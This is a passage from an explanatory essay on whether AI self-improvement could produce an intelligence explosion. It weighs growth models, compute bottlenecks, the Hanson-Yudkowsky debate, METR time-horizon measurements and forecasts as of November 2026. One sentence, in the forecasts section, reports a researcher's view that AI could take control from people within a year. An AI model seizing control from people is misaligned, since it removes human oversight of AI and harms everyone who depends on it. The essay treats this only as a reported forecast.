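In the example with *r* = 1.25, the same tenfold increase in pace takes about seven years, partly because the first doubling takes a year. *From AGI to ASI* reports that algorithms have recently become three to six times as efficient each year, so their efficiency doubles every five to eight months. If the first doubling took five months and *r* were 1.9, the tenfold increase in pace would take only about 15 months.

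The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. *GATE* sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, which also gives an *r* of 1.25, but each doubling takes only about 5% less time than the last. Someone watching for a few years might not notice the acceleration.

Companies bought far more computing power during the years the data cover, so all these estimates may overstate how much of the progress came from researchers rather than chips.

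### Whether researchers can replace computing power

A software-driven intelligence explosion would need AI researchers to make progress without many more chips for their experiments. Whether they could depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, ten times as many researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments and learning more from each. If σ is close to zero, research needs researchers and chips in nearly fixed proportions, so ten times as many researchers with the same chips achieve hardly more than before.

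*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on AI companies and reaches opposite answers with two models. In the baseline model, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate. In the alternative model, experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and σ is close to zero. Whitfill and Wu caution that their data were limited, especially on wages and on how much computing power the companies used for research.

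The difference depends on how small an experiment can be and still be useful. Suppose a company has as much computing power for experiments as it uses in one full training run. If a useful experiment takes 1% of a full run, the company can do 100 of them, and if it takes 0.1%, the company can do 1,000. But if ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one, the company cannot shrink its experiments, and a million AI researchers would have to share 100 of them.

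Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so each round of progress could reduce the compute needed for the next. This helps if the company uses the saved compute to run more experiments. It helps much less if the company trains more capable models instead, because an experiment that has to use 1% of a full training run's compute would then need as much compute as before.

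Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. In Anthropic's experiment with a team of Claude agents, the agents' methods did not transfer cleanly from small models to larger ones, which is a reason for caution.

If chips turned out to be the limit, AI could also help to make better ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate a probability of about 75% that progress would accelerate if AI automated chip design as well as software, and about 90% if robots also built the chip factories. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The feedback would also be slower than with software alone, because training a new model takes about three months, while producing a new stock of chips takes many months and building a factory takes years.

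### Steps that AI can't yet do

AI does not do all the research yet, and the steps it doesn't do limit how much it can speed up a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part 100 times faster, the project would go 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than 5 times faster.

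A very fast intern therefore gives much less power than its speed suggests. To get past the limit, AI has to take over more of the remaining steps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model in which better technology has two separate effects. It makes AI's research cheaper, and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the model, a 1% advance in technology shrinks that share by μ%, but nobody has yet measured μ well.

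Suppose people now do 20% of the work and technology improves by ten doublings, or about 1,000 times. If μ is 0.5, the human share falls to about 0.6%, and the maximum speed-up rises from 5 times to 160 times. If μ is 0.1, the human share falls only to 10%, and the maximum rises to 10 times. If μ is zero, the maximum stays at 5 times, because AI becomes cheaper at the same tasks but doesn't learn any new ones.

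Faster training code and cheaper models help an AI intern do more of what it already does. They lead to the genius stage only if they also produce research taste, which is probably the main thing humans still contribute. More efficient training lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips, but it is an open question whether a more capable model has better taste. The growth models assume an answer to that question.

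Chan and colleagues report a theoretical result by Davidson and others that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They mention two other limits. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, although models can now learn from their own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. Long training runs take time however large the workforce is, although companies can improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

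They conclude that automation had not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

### Many small gains

The growth models treat progress as one quantity that feeds back into itself. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) estimates the combined effect of many small gains without such feedback. Turchin counts about 30 levels of improvement, from faster chips to new subprograms. If each gave only a twofold improvement and then ran out, the total improvement would be 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billionfold.

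Turchin's evidence that gains multiply comes from computer chess. Adding processors gives a chess program diminishing returns, and so does making each processor faster. But when researchers did both, the combined effect was the product of the separate effects.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each level gave a 10% improvement instead of a doubling, 30 levels would give a factor of 17. If each level gave a doubling but only ten were independent, the factor would be about 1,000. Many levels probably aren't independent. For example, tidier code and faster chips both save time on the same calculations, and neither helps a researcher who has to wait for an experiment to finish.

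It is also unclear what would become a billion times better. Turchin suggests that an intelligence ten times better would win ten games for every loss, but an AI that wins a billion games for every loss is not necessarily a billion times better at research.

Turchin is more cautious about recursion itself, because testing takes time. To confirm that a new version of a chess program is 1% better, a developer has to run more than 10,000 games, which takes about a day on a home computer. An AI that improved itself in 1% steps would need about 70 of them to double its performance, and would have to test each one. As the AI became more complex, it would also have more hidden ways to fail. The extra testing could cancel out the extra ability, and nobody knows which would grow faster.

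Turchin's argument therefore supports a large but limited improvement better than it supports the claim that each stage gives enough power to reach the next. It fits recent progress reasonably well. AI companies have combined more chips with better data, algorithms and scaffolds, and no single one of these accounts for the whole improvement. But people supplied most of the ideas, and many of Turchin's levels, such as getting more hardware, require money and cooperation from others.

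### Forecasts from November 2026

The newest evidence on whether each stage gives enough power to reach the next is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from an eleven-week investigation, published on 5 November, that used an index combining Anthropic's scores on many tests. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards.

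METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed matters most for the propulsion claim. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. On the same figures, removing AI's contribution would lower the pace from 1.9 to about 1.2 times the earlier rate, a drop of a little over a third. That would make AI a large source of progress, but people and chips would still supply most of it.

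Lifland and colleagues, who work on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, had not expected this. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

On 10 November, all the authors of the new update forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, their milestone for the genius stage, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

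| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |

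Most of these methods extend a recent trend and leave out any further speed-up from automation, so forecasts of late 2027 require only that the recent pace continues. But a trend in measured ability may not continue until AI can replace the best human researchers, especially if the last steps are the hardest. Staff may also overstate how much AI helps them, as programmers did in METR's trial.

The February date is the only one in the table that comes from a full model of how automation feeds back into progress, but it is also the weakest. It uses only the rare simulations in which AI's speed-up had reached 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

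METR's estimate is uncertain too. Progress became 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how hard the tests are assumed to be. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone could have made progress 1.08 to 2.5 times as fast. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable answers, so the index may rise quickly while research taste improves slowly.

The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that by early 2026 the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. In the spring, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the same scenario, according to METR's figures. The forecasters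 have openly revised their forecasts as evidence arrived, but such large changes within a year also show that the evidence leaves the date very uncertain.

Other people revised their forecasts after METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take control from people within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was more cautious and expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical.

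An older survey of AI researchers supports the sceptics who doubt that each stage gives enough power to reach the next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2024 paper in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Answers to similar questions had changed little over the years, but researchers answered this survey before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies.

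## Whether the climb would be smooth

The smoothness claim rules out sudden jumps and long halts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology and the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the airspeed record usually rises by 10 km/h a year and a new engine raises it by 500 km/h in one flight, that is a jump of 50 years.

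The length of software task that AI models can complete doubled about every seven months until 2025, which is an elevenfold rise in two years. It would therefore be reasonable to speak of a jump if a single new model could handle tasks eleven times as long as its predecessor could, making two years of progress at once. A halt would be two years or more in which the best systems barely improved although companies kept investing in them.

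### The case for jumps

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI very quickly improving its own abilities. Hanson doubted that it would happen. Yudkowsky expected AI's growth curve to contain an "upward cliff" and gave several possible causes, which he said did not all have to be true.

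One of Yudkowsky's examples was the difference between apes and humans. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and most of its architecture seems to be the same. Yudkowsky saw no sign that evolving humans from apes had taken a thousand times as much selection as producing apes in the first place. Yet only humans build spacecraft. If modest changes to a brain can make that much difference, modest changes to an AI might too.

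Another possible cause was a threshold in self-improvement, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons produces *k* times as many in the next. If *k* is 0.9994, the number of neutrons halves over about 1,155 generations. If *k* is 1.0006, it doubles over the same number and keeps doubling. Yudkowsky pointed out that each doubling can take as little as a tenth of a second. An engineer who raised *k* slowly and evenly would see little happen until it passed 1, and might then have no time to react.

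The comparison shows how a gradual cause can have a sudden effect, but the effect is sudden because neutron generations are so short. If an AI company trained a new model every three months and each round of improvement were 1.0006 times as large as the last, the size of the rounds would take almost 290 years to double. Crossing the threshold produces a jump only if the rounds are very short or the multiplier rises well above 1.

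Yudkowsky also asked what would have happened to computer chips if the researchers designing them had run on the latest chips. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months. In the simplest case, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 because the researchers now think twice as fast, the one after that takes 4.5, and so on, so all the doublings together take three years. This growth has no jumps, but by the end it is too fast for people to follow.

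### The case for gradual change

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success, and why a self-improving AI should be any more plausible.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had developed the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, and was using its own tools. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

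Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Bursts in which tools improve one another usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows. He also thought a fourfold difference in brain size was far too little evidence that evolution had escaped diminishing returns.

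Yudkowsky answered that AIs with different designs could not easily trade improvements, so one system's gains would stay with that system. This was a fair description of AI in 2008. In 2026 the leading models all use the transformer design, and a training method that works for one can often be adapted for another, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But Hanson had also defended Cyc, Lenat's store of hand-entered knowledge. Language models acquired their knowledge by applying one general method to a vast amount of text, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a few insights can matter a great deal.

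*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor in defending gradual change. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. The worse AI would already be very valuable, so people would use it widely and the world would begin to change before the better one arrived. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it.

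Christiano also answered the comparison with apes. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so they are bad at both, and a small change in what evolution selected for could bring a large gain. AI developers try to build useful abilities from the start and are less likely to miss such a large gain.

Christiano's version of gradual change is still very fast. He defined it as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

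The argument works only if a slightly worse version is only slightly less useful. This isn't true of everything, since a bomb with too little uranium for a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion. But so far it has been true of AI programmers. Anthropic describes how its staff first copied short snippets from chatbots, then had agents edit whole files, and by mid-2026 handed over hours of work to agents that could delegate to other agents. People used even the earlier, weaker versions. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* had predicted something similar, that self-improvement would start more gradually if people added and improved an AI's skills one at a time.

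History offers some evidence of how common jumps are. In a study published in 2020, AI Impacts examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Twelve of the trends contained at least one of the large jumps. The researchers chose many of the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

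Nuclear weapons, one of the ten events, produced a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, but no clear jump in the energy released per dollar. Large jumps are therefore unusual but do happen, and whether an invention counts as one can depend on the measure used.

### How steady gains can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the AI has to get every one right. If the chance of success at each step is *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*<sup>20</sup>. The number of steps the AI can complete half the time is log(0.5) / log(*p*).

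| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

An AI whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% goes from nearly always failing the task to usually completing it. Someone who sees only the finished work might call this a jump, although the AI may have improved a little every month. Each time the error rate per step halves, the AI can complete tasks about twice as long. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their results don't follow these figures exactly, but even small error rates still make long tasks hard to complete.

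This arithmetic is behind much of the dispute over "emergent" abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, and that could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero at multi-digit arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at that size.

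Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most such jumps came from the scoring. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave the same models partial credit, scores rose smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large benchmark appeared under just two measures, one of which was exact match.

The scoring explanation has held up well for many of the original examples. But a sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the right total, so the models' usefulness did change suddenly. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. A few abilities may therefore have real thresholds.

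Mathematical discovery is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because a model either finds a proof or doesn't. Between 1990 and 2026, the best known exponent of matrix multiplication fell from 2.3755 to 2.3712, or about 0.00012 a year. At that rate, the drop to 2.25 that OpenAI's model achieved would have taken about a thousand years. At the average rate since Strassen's method of 1969, it would have taken 16 years. The result was a jump by either measure, but the model may have been only somewhat better than its predecessor, since an AI whose abilities rise smoothly can still produce sudden, unexpected results.

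A more general difficulty is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares AI benchmarks with a thermometer. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but nobody knows whether five more points on a benchmark always mean the same gain in ability. Benchmarks can therefore rank models without showing how far apart they are. *General capability* adds that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success is transformative and a higher success rate matters much less. So whether progress contains a jump depends partly on what people choose to measure.

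### How long a task AI can complete

The most widely used measure of AI progress at software work tries to solve this by using human time as its unit. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

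1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the human time and *h* is the time horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

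where *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. In practice, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The agents themselves usually finish several times faster than people do.

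In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It then enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
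| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress has sped up on both the old and new sets of tasks, but the recent rise looks steeper on the new set. Switching to the new tasks raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by more than half.

By the new estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late 2025. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,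 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's enlarged collection had only 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

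The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because making every time horizon twice as long leaves the doubling time the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. In that case, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would have been faster than METR reports.

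The tasks also differ from ordinary work in that they are self-contained, have clear instructions and mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can mark the answers, and METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such tests with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. It uses a stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Extending METR's results with scores on a general index of AI ability gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times as long as the horizon of OpenAI's agents in real work and 177 times as long as that of Google's, which puts the real-work horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the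 ratios fall to 33 and 41.

Part of this gap may come from tasks nobody could complete as set, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks at a company are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore. Naam also finds that the time horizon of OpenAI's agents at work grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on the benchmark trend. Progress may therefore be slower in practice than on METR's graph.

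### Whether the faster trend is a break

When the doubling time for time horizons falls from seven months to four, they grow 64-fold over two years instead of 11-fold, but this faster growth is not in itself a jump.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked for jumps and found no very large ones. There had seemed to be good reasons to expect one in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and several had done training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks more like a gradual acceleration than a sudden break.

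The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was among the largest in the record. The estimated time horizon rose 2.25-fold in two and a half months, which equals eight months of progress at the old rate and is well short of a two-year jump. However, if the true value for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, the top of the confidence interval, the step equalled just over two years of progress, and if it was 5.3 hours, there was no progress. METR's measurements are now too imprecise to rule out a jump between two models.

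Some of the acceleration may come from measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would appear to speed up as its time horizon passed through the easier range.

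METR estimates that leading models crossed that stretch between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour. This could explain some of the rapid growth in 2024, but not the growth from early 2025 onward. Over the year after that, the time horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

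*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had increased their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly because they started from so little, and that this would end once it made up a sizable fraction of all the computing they buy. If so, the faster trend came from one human innovation and is little evidence about self-improvement.

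METR's investigation of Anthropic provides some evidence against that explanation, since METR attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after it. When the company's unreleased models are included, the record looks like continuous acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

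### The width of the human range

Even steady progress could feel like a jump if AI passed through the human range quickly. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks wide only to people. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are in almost the same place, because their brains have the same parts and are about the same size. A system that climbed this scale steadily would spend little time between them.

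In games, machines have taken much longer than this suggests. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about half a century to go from the level of a human beginner to beating the world's best players, and that Go programs took more than 30 years. Image recognition improved faster. On one well-known test of naming the object in a photograph, AI took about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

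A chess beginner and a world champion have very similar brains, but the beginner would lose practically every game. So similar brains are a poor guide to how long engineers will take to close a gap in skill. That depends more on how fast their methods and computers improve. Go shows how much the pace can change. Go programs improved slowly for decades, but then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, five months later. AlphaGo Zero later went from beginner to champion level in days, although researchers had needed decades to find its method.

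In programming, AI has moved through part of the human range quickly but not instantly. Time horizons grew 180-fold in two years, from about 4 minutes to 12 hours, with many models in between. METR's human times are for people who are new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires. A 12-hour time horizon is therefore roughly a day and a half of a newcomer's work, and an experienced employee who knew the code might finish much faster.

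These are an intern's tasks, and the time horizon does not measure the abilities that separate an intern from the people who decide what to build. AI could move through the first part of the range in two years and then spend much longer on the second. Its abilities are so uneven that it will not reach human level in all of them at once, which makes a sudden passage through the whole range less likely. A sudden passage could still come late, if AI lacked only one ability it needed to do the rest of the work.

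### The case for a plateau

Progress through the proposed stages has already stalled once, for the 45 years between EURISKO's first tournament win and OpenAI's research intern. The claim that the climb would be smooth is therefore false for the sequence as a whole, and can only be true from the intern stage upwards.

Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, describes a second halt as one of three possible futures. Many of the trends in the report look exponential, but each could be the early part of an S-curve, which rises faster and faster before flattening out. This could happen if bigger training runs never produce the judgement of a great researcher. Progress could also slow if companies can't get enough chips, electricity or grid connections. An outside shock, such as a loss of chip supplies, could stop it more abruptly.

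Anthropic considers this future unlikely because every ability it can measure, including code quality and success at open-ended tasks, has so far followed the same rising curve. METR likewise sees no slowdown in time horizons and has not fitted an S-curve to them. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

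For the same reason, the fact that the trend has not yet bent is only weak evidence that it won't bend soon. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the final level already reached. If the doubling time starts at four months, it is still only about 4.4 months when ability reaches 10% of its final level, a change too small for METR to detect. About 13 months later, ability would be at half its final level, growing at half the original rate, and could at most double again.

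A saturated benchmark can also make progress seem to have stopped when it hasn't. In CORE-Bench, models try to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum fifteen months later, so their scores had to level off even if their abilities kept improving. Scores on many tests level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or impossible to answer. METR has the same problem with its longest tasks, and until it has harder ones, it could miss a real halt as easily as a jump.
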